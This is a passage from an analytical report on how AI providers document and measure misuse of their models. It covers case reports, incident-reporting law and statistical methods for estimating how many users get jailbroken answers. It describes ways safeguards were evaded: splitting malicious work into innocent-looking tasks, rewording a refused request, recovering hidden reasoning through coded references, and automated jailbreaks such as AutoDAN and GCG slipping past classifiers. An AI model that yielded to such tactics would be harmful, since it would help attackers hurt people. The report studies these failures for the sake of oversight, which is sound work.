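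All of the misuse except one distillation case involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is weak evidence that the safeguards on the stronger Fable 5 work, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months covered. Better evidence is that Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies accused of distillation, tried to extract Fable's cyber skills and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's best model, because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. A count of blocked requests on Fable would have shown the safeguards succeeding but not Zhipu's switch to other models.

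Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than he would have caused without it. It considers three aspects:

- **Speed.** One break-in went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- **Scale.** A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using almost the same method each time.
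- **Depth.** An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, tried to recruit informants in Syria in the local dialect. Claude wrote his messages and translated the replies as they arrived.

These figures describe what attackers did with AI. To measure uplift, Anthropic would also need to know what the same people would have achieved without AI. It mostly relies on its investigators' judgement that the work would once have taken a team. This is often plausible, but the recruiter in Syria could have used another translation tool, and a skilled intruder with a stolen token may not need three hours. The closest Anthropic comes to a before-and-after comparison is its account of a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. It says the unit once needed many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month, but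 it doesn't give the unit's earlier output.

The report also gives confidence levels for its claims about who attackers were, but not for its estimates of how much Claude helped them. It attributes one influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, and identifies the Syrian recruiter as a contractor for Chinese state security with low confidence. It does rate influence operations on a common scale, placing eight of its nine cases in categories from 1 (the Kenyan campaign) to 4 (the Russian operation in the Central African Republic).

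In the report, Anthropic is unusually open about safeguards that failed. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it did less well when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks across several sessions. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user whom Anthropic linked to a police academy. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for state control. In a related case, it cooperated over many sessions without any intervention. Outsiders can learn more about the safeguards from these details than from the number of banned accounts, though ten requests from one user are far too few to estimate a refusal rate.

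In the biology cases, Anthropic withholds the names of institutions and countries and many details about the organisms and methods. It says that identifying the scientists could endanger them. One of Anthropic's main reasons for concern in the first case was that the work was to take place at a military research institute, but an outside biologist can't check this without the institute's name.

Anthropic also mentions a search of 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", which found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have been put to harmful use. This design is much better than a collection of notable cases because it covers a defined group of users over a defined period, so repeating the search next year could show a trend. The result would be more informative if Anthropic said how many of the 35 efforts caused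 concern.

### How do the four companies' reports compare?

The companies' reports leave out different information. The table compares four reports: Anthropic's from September 2026, OpenAI's from June 2026, Google's from January 2025 on state-backed users of Gemini, and one that Microsoft published with OpenAI in February 2024 on five state-linked hacking groups. Google and Microsoft have published more since then, but the reports in the table show their approach.

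| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Some start dates and durations | No dates for first use or bans | None for individual accounts | None for individual accounts |
| Model | Model families, with versions in some cases | "ChatGPT" or "our models" | Gemini | OpenAI's models, without versions |
| Access route | Often given, such as stolen keys or resellers | ChatGPT accounts reached through VPNs | The Gemini assistant | Not given |
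| Requests and answers | Detailed, with some refusals | Detailed, with some refusals | Examples grouped by country and type of task | Short descriptions for each group |
| Detection | Tips named; otherwise mostly "internal investigations" | Not given | Starts from groups that Google tracks | Starts from groups that Microsoft tracks |
| Action | Bans, and often shared indicators | Bans | General descriptions | Accounts disabled |
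| Effect | Uplift in words; Breakout Scale for influence operations | Breakout Scale | Faster work, no new capabilities | No novel techniques |

Google and Microsoft run large security businesses that already track hacking groups, so they can look up what a known group did with a model. These searches give them good evidence of who the users are but miss anyone not already tracked. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's report, who worked alone with stolen keys, could easily have escaped such a search.

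OpenAI's June report gives a good account of what the models produced. When one user asked for an idea for a system to monitor public opinion online, ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. Readers can judge from this that the help was slight. However, the report describes the users only as two "clusters" of accounts, without saying how many accounts there were. In October OpenAI again gave no number for the Russian and Iranian accounts, according to CNA, although it counted nearly 100 articles that the Iranian operation had placed in real news outlets under seven invented bylines.

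OpenAI also doesn't choose its cases by severity alone. The two campaigns in its June report attracted almost no attention and would hardly be among its five worst cases. One attacked American data centres, and the other was linked to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI itself. The company had good reasons to publish them, but it was also the victim in both cases. Anthropic's selection suits its arguments too. It concludes from its biology cases that providers need to retain customers' data and should offer the strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users. Both conclusions may be right, but they are based on cases that Anthropic chose itself.

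Providers can usually see a scam's conversations but not its payments. OpenAI reported on a network advertising jobs in Cambodia. The scammers' messages suggested that they might have dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims had apparently lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify these losses and did not know the total. An entry for such a case should therefore separate what the provider saw from what the criminals claimed.

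Published cases are also a tiny part of all enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts just over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news article, reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for distillation alone. These numbers aren't directly comparable because a network can contain many accounts, but readers couldn't work out the number of accounts from the number of published networks.

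Lawsuits sometimes reveal more detail than voluntary reports. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to reach OpenAI's models on Azure, bypass their safeguards and sell access to others. To get court orders against the group, Microsoft had to explain how the scheme worked and what evidence it had. But litigation is slow and expensive, and companies will disclose incidents this way only when they want something from a court.

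### 67% of which accounts?

The study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse is the largest published collection of cases from a provider. Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations. They found that 560 accounts (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the 832 accounts as "just a subset" of those it banned, chosen because the company had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly. *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) instead applies the 67% figure to all the accounts Anthropic banned for breaking its rules during the year.

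Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone. If 67% of them belonged to malware developers, that would be about 970,000 accounts. The study found 560, or 0.04% of the banned accounts. Neither percentage is an estimate of the true share, because nobody has examined a random sample of the other accounts.

The headline also misdescribes the 67%, which is the share of the 832 banned accounts that wrote malware. Anthropic banned all 832 for malicious cyber activity, so the share that used AI for cyber misuse is necessarily 100%. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, correctly gives the figure as "67.3% of the 832 accounts".

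The figure could be far off even for cyber bans alone. In a hypothetical example, a provider bans 10,000 accounts for cyber misuse. It closes 9,000 of them after a few requests, and 10% of these had been used to request malware. The other 1,000 were active long enough to leave a detailed record, and 70% of these had been used to write malware.

| | Accounts | Wrote malware | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
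| Closed after a few requests | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| Left a detailed record | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| All cyber bans | 10,000 | 1,600 | 16% |

A study of the accounts with enough detail would correctly calculate a figure of 70%. Anthropic's selection rule probably skews towards long-lived accounts in the same way, so the faster the company closes an account, the less likely that account is to appear in its research.

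The same rule may affect other findings. The median account used 16 attack techniques, but an account used only to request one phishing email would have left little to analyse. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which may partly be because a coding agent leaves a long record of commands. Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. They base this on a larger share of the sample scoring as medium risk or higher, but that share does not measure the number of attackers.

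Comparisons within the sample are more reliable. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Their average risk score was about ten points above the sample average. This helps a provider decide which accounts to investigate first, although part of the gap may come from how the score weighs lateral movement.

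Anthropic could prevent most of these misunderstandings by publishing three more numbers next to the 832: how many accounts it banned that year, how many of those it banned for cyber misuse, and how many of those it investigated. If it also described a random sample of the remaining cyber bans, even in one sentence each, readers could see how unusual the detailed cases are.

### When does the law require a report?

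Recent rules in the EU, California and New York require some AI developers to report incidents to a public authority. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to meet that duty. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's definitions.

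| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The model's involvement, direct or indirect, in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger an authority such as the police |
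| RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

Ordinary customer misuse doesn't qualify under any of them. In California, one kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have played a particular part, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The other kinds have little to do with what customers do: stolen or altered model weights that lead to someone being hurt, loss of control over a model that leads to someone being hurt, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

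The EU's threshold is much lower, since one death can be enough. A campaign like GTG-1002, which broke into several organisations, might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, but in California it would count only if the damage reached the catastrophic level. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge would fall under the EU's ten-day rule if it happened in Europe and the chatbot had contributed, but eight deaths would be too few to meet California's definition of a catastrophe.

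All three sets of rules mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Anthropic's five biology cases would probably not require a report anywhere, because no one is known to have been hurt, and neither would the Yemeni group's failed rocket test. Yet a warning might still help in these cases, and a provider that stops a dangerous project early may have less to report than one that stops it late.

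The deadlines also start when the provider learns of an incident or of its model's part in it, so a provider that takes three months to discover an attack can still report it on time.

The EU code is nevertheless nearly a ready-made template for Campos's log. A full report includes when the incident began and ended, the harm and the victims, the model, the chain of events, and the developer's response. It also includes an analysis of causes, covering the user's inputs, the outputs that contributed, and any safeguards that failed. The developer should add related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. The main thing missing is uplift, since the code doesn't require developers to report what the user could have done without the model.

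US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material whenever they become aware of it, however small the case. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI can publish exact half-yearly counts of such reports. A similar duty to report confirmed attempts to get help with biological weapons would produce a count as well as individual cases. It would also need a much clearer definition of what to report, because services can match an image against known material, but a grant application on poxviruses could come from a vaccine researcher.

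### Who should see the logs?

The best reason to publish case details is that outsiders can check some of them. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi networks and used that access to infect guests' phones and computers. Microsoft had already published a report on the same technique in July 2026. Another case, a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, closely matched a product brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked files three years earlier. In both cases, the outside evidence makes it more likely that the operation was real, but it cannot confirm what Claude contributed, which only the logs record.

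Published details can also help other providers. In September Anthropic explained how two Chinese companies had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by saving a coded reference to it from one conversation and getting Claude to expand the reference in another. OKdiario reports that OpenAI tested its own models against attacks with the same aim. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures come from OpenAI's internal test, but they suggest that the weakness was not limited to Claude.

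The privacy objection is stronger for complete logs than for summaries. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys, so the accounts' logs mix his requests with the work of innocent customers. Some users of the dating apps told Claude's invented characters about serious illnesses. Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, so the logs of its fake accounts include requests from people who did not know they were using an Anthropic model. One of these customers had uploaded surveillance footage of a man the customer was tracking, who had even less choice about appearing in the logs.

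Removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous. Anthropic doesn't name the members of the hacking group in Hunan, but it says that two are undergraduates, what they study, where one of them did an internship and which company he hoped to join. His classmates could probably identify him. Anthropic might consider this acceptable for someone it accuses of espionage, but the same amount of detail about a victim would be a serious breach of privacy.

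Publishing a report can also disrupt an investigation by revealing to suspects what the provider knows. The Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware when they did. Once an address or file name is public, a group like this can replace it quickly. Providers therefore share some indicators privately. In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave Apple and Google the publisher identities behind the apps' store listings and left those out of its public report.

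Published jailbreaks would help some attackers more than others. One company trying to copy Claude sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. It could find weaknesses without help. A novice looking for advice on poisons would gain more, because a working prompt in a public report would save him most of the effort. A provider can reduce this risk by describing the type of technique without printing the prompt, and by waiting to publish until it has fixed the problem. But other providers may remain exposed to the same weakness while it waits.

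Most of these objections apply to publishing the logs, not to sharing them with a regulator. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymized annual summary from 2027. The same arrangement could work for the five worst cases. The provider would publish an entry for each, with exact or approximate dates, the model, the access route, a paraphrase of the requests, the result and the estimated uplift. The regulator would receive the underlying logs, with victims' details removed where they aren't needed, and could check whether each public entry describes them fairly.

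This would also create a central file of dangerous material, which hackers and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. For biology cases, it may be safer for the regulator's experts to read the logs on the provider's premises and take nothing away. A regulator could also ask to see all serious cases from one randomly chosen week, so that the provider could not pick cases for their news value or for how well they support its policies.

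## How many users get jailbroken answers?

A case report can show that one person got dangerous help from a hosted model, but not how many others did the same that month. Campos's monthly estimate of the number of users with meaningful jailbroken interactions would show this, but no provider publishes it.

Even a provider that wanted to count the users who get jailbroken answers would find it hard. Those who get real help from a jailbreak are probably a tiny fraction of all users, so a monitor that wrongly flags even a small share of the others can produce more false alarms than true cases.

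### Which users would count?

Suppose a provider has 10 million users in a month, and 20,000 of them try a jailbreak. For 5,000 of those, the safeguards fail and the model gives an answer it should have withheld. For 1,000 of those, the answer really helps them do something harmful. A press release could describe the 20,000, the 5,000 or the 1,000 as "users who jailbroke the model", but only the 1,000 match what Campos asked for.

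The number of jailbreak attempts mostly reflects what users want, while the share that succeed reflects how good the safeguards are. Whether a success is meaningful depends on the content of the answer. *SceneJailEval*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, gives each exchange a yes-or-no verdict on whether a jailbreak happened and a separate score for harm. The harm score includes factual accuracy, on which a chemically invalid poison recipe gets 0 out of 5. The paper also checks for answers that open with a refusal and then help anyway, which a monitor that looks only for refusals would record as failed attempts.

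A provider could call an interaction meaningful when its harm score passes a published threshold. It would also have to say whether help that is freely available elsewhere counts. On the severity scales, jailbreaks that provide such help get no credit for capability gain. One rude or shocking reply should not be enough. In his testing work, Davies similarly distinguishes a single toxic reply from a method that repeatedly yields accurate, harmful information.

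The result depends as much on whether the provider counts users, messages or accounts as it does on the threshold. If the 10 million users send a billion messages and the 1,000 get 5,000 meaningful answers between them, 0.01% of users are affected but only 0.0005% of messages. If the provider counted accounts, the Bangladeshi fake-news operator would count as 29 users. A reseller's account would count as one, however many customers shared it. An API provider can count accounts exactly, but it has to estimate the number of people from payment details, logins and whatever identifiers its customers send.

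Campos wanted the absolute number, which is more useful to someone worried about attacks, but the share of users is more useful for judging the safeguards. If the provider grows from 10 million to 20 million users and the number getting harmful help rises from 1,000 to 1,500, that number has risen by 50% while the share has fallen by a quarter.

### Why the monitor's own count is far too high

Suppose the provider's monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would be very good.

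| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a meaningful jailbroken answer | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Did not | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,799 | 9,989,201 | 10,000,000 |

The monitor flags about 10,800 users, and only 7% of them qualify. A provider that published the number of flagged users as its estimate would overstate the problem almost elevenfold.

A standard method, known as the Rogan-Gladen correction, removes this error when the provider knows how accurate its monitor is. If a share $p$ of users truly qualify, the monitor flags a share equal to $p$ times the sensitivity, plus $(1-p)$ times the false-positive rate. Solving for $p$ gives

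$$p = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The top line subtracts the false alarms to be expected if nobody qualified, and the bottom line makes up for the cases that the monitor misses. Here the result is

$$p = \frac{0.0010799 + 0.999 - 1}{0.8 + 0.999 - 1} = \frac{0.0000799}{0.799} = 0.0001$$

or 1,000 users out of 10 million, which is correct. But the provider has to know the two error rates, and an error in one matters far more than an error in the other. In the next table the provider always assumes 80% and 99.9%, while the monitor's true performance varies.

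| True sensitivity | True specificity | Users flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% | 10,799 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 99.9% | 10,699 | 875 |
| 80% | 99.89% | 11,799 | 2,250 |
| 80% | 99.91% | 9,799 | −250 |

Overstating sensitivity by ten percentage points lowers the estimated number of users by an eighth, but overstating specificity by just 0.01 percentage points more than doubles it. Understating specificity by the same amount makes the estimate negative.

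Social platforms have the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels sampled content, and shows that when violations are rare, the false-positive rate dominates the error. The relative error of the uncorrected figure is roughly the false-positive rate divided by the true prevalence, minus a small term for missed cases. In the example this is 0.001 / 0.0001 − 0.2, or 9.8, so the uncorrected figure is 10.8 times the true one. The system normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once false positives reach about a tenth of the measured level. The jailbreak monitor is far above that threshold, because false positives make up more than nine-tenths of its measured level.

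A provider also has to include its uncertainty about the error rates in the published margin of error, which would otherwise be much too narrow. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often language models give authoritarian answers, uses the same correction under the name "adjusted count". It calculates its margins by repeatedly resampling both the models' answers and the human-labelled data behind the error rates.

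The true margin of error on the number of users who get jailbroken answers could be very wide. Reviewers would have to check about 384,000 harmless users to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, and the corrected estimate could still be off by 1,250 users in either direction.

It is easier to have people review the flagged users. If they check all 10,799 and confirm 800, they remove the false alarms, so the provider no longer needs to know the monitor's specificity. Dividing 800 by the monitor's sensitivity of 80% again gives an estimate of 1,000 qualifying users. This estimate still depends on how many qualifying users the monitor missed, which reviewing flagged users can't reveal.

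### Searching for the users the monitor missed

A provider can look for missed cases by reviewing users at random. A sample of 10,000 would include one of the 1,000 qualifying users on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would include none. If the true share of qualifying users is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ users is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Finding none in 10,000 is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 3,000 qualifying users among the 10 million.

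Researchers who measure rare failures of AI models treat empty samples the same way. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate wherever a test found no failures. In one of its direct counts, a model failed 8 times in 100,000 outputs, a rate close to the one in the jailbreak example. If reviewers found 8 qualifying users in a random sample of 100,000, the total among 10 million could still be from about 350 to 1,600.

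The provider can learn more from the same amount of reviewing by sampling flagged and unflagged users separately. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 flagged users and find 74 who qualify. They can then estimate that about 800 of all flagged users qualify, give or take 170. Next, they check 10,000 unflagged users. Only one in 50,000 unflagged users qualifies, so there is an 82% chance that the reviewers find nobody. That result would be consistent with up to about 3,000 qualifying users among all those unflagged. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the unflagged users.

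If the reviewers checked 100,000 unflagged users, they would find two qualifying users on average. The provider could then report about 1,000 qualifying users in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 750 to 1,550. This estimate would be useful, but at ten minutes per user, producing it would take more than 100 full-time reviewers every month. They would have to read a month of each user's exchanges, because one dangerous answer may be among hundreds of ordinary ones. A language model could read everything first and pass on only what looks suspicious, but the provider would then need to know how many dangerous answers the model misses.

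Sampling also requires stored traffic. A provider that deletes ordinary traffic after 30 days would have to sample throughout the month. Traffic from customers with zero data retention can't be sampled, so the provider would need to report what share of users the estimate covers.

### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube has published a figure of this kind since 2021, when *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* announced a quarterly estimate of the share of views that go to videos breaking the site's rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, has reviewers judge the videos, and excludes spam. Because the estimate counts views, forbidden videos affect it more the more they are watched.

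Google paid Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to assess the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) reports a rate of 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of 0.01 percentage points. In his conclusion, Barnett gives the rate as about 0.01%, apparently confusing it with the margin. He approved of the method, but he did not have the underlying data and did not assess how well the reviewers judged the videos.

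YouTube samples some views at higher rates than others. A classifier scores videos for risk, and YouTube divides views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos without a score. It reviews thousands of views every day and adjusts how many come from each group based on violation rates over the previous 90 days. Barnett illustrates this with an invented population and a daily sample of 4,000 views.

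| Group | Share of views | Violation rate | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 52.5% |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 20.7% |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 14.6% |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 6.4% |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 5.9% |

The standard deviation of the daily estimate is 0.054 points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to be as precise. Barnett also tried nine groups instead of five, but this lowered the standard deviation only to 0.052. The lowest-risk group takes more than half of the reviewers' time and still accounts for about half of the remaining sampling variance.

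An API provider could copy this design by ranking its unflagged users by suspicion. It should probably look back over less than 90 days, because a new jailbreak can spread quickly through users who previously looked safe. Barnett suggests that YouTube consider 30 days.

The estimate would be less precise than YouTube's, because jailbroken users in the example are 18 times as rare as forbidden views on YouTube. At 4,000 a day, YouTube reviews about 364,000 views a quarter, and its margin of error is an eighteenth of its estimate. A simple random sample of 364,000 users would include about 36 of the 1,000 jailbroken users and give an estimate of 1,000, plus or minus about 330, a margin of about a third.

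YouTube's figure also changes when its rules do. YouTube notes that stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025 caused a slight increase. Firstpost's *YouTube discloses new violative view rate metric* points out that the company makes the rulings itself, and that a more lenient company would find fewer violations. A model provider has the same freedom. If it starts allowing a kind of request that it used to forbid, users no longer need a jailbreak and would drop out of the count, even though they are getting the same help as before. To keep the series comparable, the provider could judge a sample of old and new traffic by the same rules whenever it changes them.

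Firstpost reports that YouTube chose a percentage over a total because it shows how large the problem is relative to the whole platform. A model provider could publish both the share and its number of active users, so readers can also work out the total Campos asked for.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

A provider can also compare two detectors to estimate how many users it misses. Biologists count fish this way. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many turn up in the next catch.

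Suppose one detector reads prompts and finds 300 qualifying users. Another searches answers for dangerous content and finds 200. Reviewers confirm all of them, and 60 are on both lists. The answer detector therefore found 60 of the prompt detector's 300, or 20%. If it finds 20% of all qualifying users, its 200 imply a total of

$$\frac{300 \times 200}{60} = 1{,}000$$

Together the detectors have identified 440 people, which leaves an estimated 560 unidentified. That estimate has a margin of about 180 either way because the overlap between the detectors varies by chance.

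The estimate assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that a user caught by one is no more likely than other users to be caught by the second. This is rarely true, because clumsy attackers tend to trigger both detectors and skilled ones may avoid both. If another 1,000 users share a jailbreak that neither detector recognises, the true total is 2,000, but the counts are still 300, 200 and 60. The estimate therefore stays at 1,000, half the true total, and the error can't be detected from the counts.

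The formula can also overestimate the total. If one detector mainly catches biology misuse and the other mainly catches hacking, they will flag few of the same users. With an overlap of 20, the formula would give 3,000 even if the true total were 1,000. A provider should therefore apply the method separately to each kind of misuse, using detectors that work as differently as possible.

### What JailbreaksOverTime shows about detectors

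Real jailbreaks give some idea of how far two detectors depart from independence. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tested two detectors on jailbreaks from February to December 2023. One is a classifier that reads only the prompt. The other, which they call active monitoring, looks at what a prompt can do:

1. It selects prompts that produced a harmful answer.
2. It separates the jailbreak from the harmful request attached to it.
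3. It attaches ten other harmful requests to the same jailbreak and sends them to a small test model.
4. It flags the prompt if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, but only 75% of those that the classifier had missed. So even two detectors built on very different principles tend to miss the same jailbreaks, and an estimate of the total number of jailbreaks based on their overlap would be too low. The error would be small for these detectors, because each catches nearly everything in the collection, but much larger for detectors that find only 20% or 30% of cases.

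Piet and colleagues also show that a detector's error rates change over time. They trained a classifier on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, because users switched to new ones. A provider that kept assuming the original sensitivity would underestimate the total by about 5%, which is small compared with the other errors.

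A sudden change in technique is more dangerous. Piet and colleagues tried two attacks that were not in their collection, AutoDAN and GCG, which use automated search to find text that breaks a model's safeguards. Even their regularly updated classifier caught only 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the successful GCG prompts. Suppose a provider with a classifier like this has 1,000 qualifying users, and half of them switch to AutoDAN. If the provider still assumes 99.8% sensitivity, its estimate falls to about 550. It would report that jailbreaks had almost halved in a month, even though the same number of people were getting harmful answers.

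Piet and colleagues had more success with gradual change. They retrained the classifier every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, and it matched a version retrained on true labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed about 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the unchanged version. But a provider can't tell from the classifier's verdicts when this has stopped working, because a jailbreak that the classifier mistakes for a harmless prompt goes into the next training set as harmless. Someone still has to remeasure sensitivity periodically, using jailbreaks found in some other way.

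### Can public chats supply a rate?

JailbreaksOverTime contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, so one prompt in six is a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues chose this ratio, so it is not evidence of how often real users send jailbreaks. They took 76 jailbreaks from a website where people posted and voted on them, and drew ten for each day using a model of what users would pick. Half of the model's choices favour the most popular jailbreaks, and half favour those gaining votes fastest. This produced 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts, and they attached a harmful request to each.

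The other 900 or so came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from sites such as Reddit and Discord. Piet and colleagues went through 2,674 prompts that JailbreakHub had labelled as jailbreaks, and only about a third met their stricter definition. They excluded many of the rest because these were long role-plays meant to produce sexual content and wouldn't work for any other harmful request. That definition would be wrong for Campos's purpose, because a jailbreak that works for only one question about nerve agents can still do plenty of harm.

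The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a freely accessible chatbot. The researchers found 54 jailbreaks among these roughly 19,700 prompts, or 0.27%. This is the paper's closest figure to a rate in real traffic, but it isn't the rate Campos wanted. It counts prompts rather than users, so one person could have written many of the 54. The researchers also looked only at prompts that drew a toxic answer from Mistral, an open-weight model, which doesn't show whether the original chatbot gave a harmful answer too.

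A much larger study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), found a higher figure. It combined six public collections totaling 2.2 million conversations, including about a million each from WildChat and a similar collection called LMSYS. It classified 36,288 conversations (1.6%) as successful jailbreaks and 73,941 (3.3%) as unsuccessful ones. If the same share of 10 million users got jailbroken answers, that would be 163,000 people.

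Treating Creo and colleagues' jailbreak figures as a measure of harmful help would be a serious misreading, because they define a jailbreak by toxic language. Software scored each side of a conversation for toxicity. If both the user and the model scored above 0.5, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak, and if only the user did, it counted as an unsuccessful one. Under this rule, a user who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return has achieved a jailbreak, but one who politely asks for help growing a dangerous virus and gets it has not. The rule is workable for millions of chats and suits a study of how people talk to models.

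The people in such collections are also unusual. Two of the six came from hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, where participants were trying to break models. Another came from ShareGPT, a site that invited people to post their "wildest ChatGPT conversations". These sources should contain more jailbreaks than ordinary traffic, but most of the conversations in a sample that Creo and colleagues read weren't jailbreak attempts. Serious misuse is probably rarer in such collections than in ordinary traffic, since someone planning an attack has good reason to avoid a service that publishes its users' chats.

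Public chats are better for comparing one source over time. In WildChat, the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the toxicity of the model's answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to an update of the underlying model. If they are right, users kept trying but the model complied less often, which could not be seen by counting attempts alone.

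The study's main finding was that jailbreak conversations hardly differed from normal ones on measures such as length, vocabulary and readability. So a provider designing a sample to concentrate its reviewers on risky users, as YouTube does with videos, couldn't pick those users out by how elaborate their prompts look. It would need a classifier based on what they are asking for.

### What providers have published instead

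Anthropic has disclosed one estimate of rule-breaking by its customers, measured in revenue. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that, by the company's estimate, 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian trade-press article, puts this at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion for January to September. Anthropic explained that violators keep paying until it finds them and blocks their accounts, which takes time.

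This estimate is a better guide to prevalence than a total of banned accounts because it relates violations to the size of the whole business. But it doesn't show how many users got jailbroken answers. According to Sostav, the violations include reselling access and using Claude from unsupported countries such as Russia, neither of which requires a jailbreak. Mint adds that they probably include rival AI companies training on Claude's answers. Because the estimate is based on revenue, such a company sending millions of requests would dominate it, and someone who got a dangerous answer from a free account would not count at all.

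OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of mental distress in a given week. This is a different problem, but it is the closest anyone has come to the method needed to estimate Campos's number.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
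| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) converted the percentage in the second row into a number of people. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them is over a million.

The figures in the table depend heavily on definitions. Emotional attachment looks five times as common by user as by message. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. To get a monthly total, a provider would have to link each user's activity across the whole month, because multiplying a weekly figure by four could count the same person more than once. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal intent each week, the monthly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to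 4.8 million, if they were all different.

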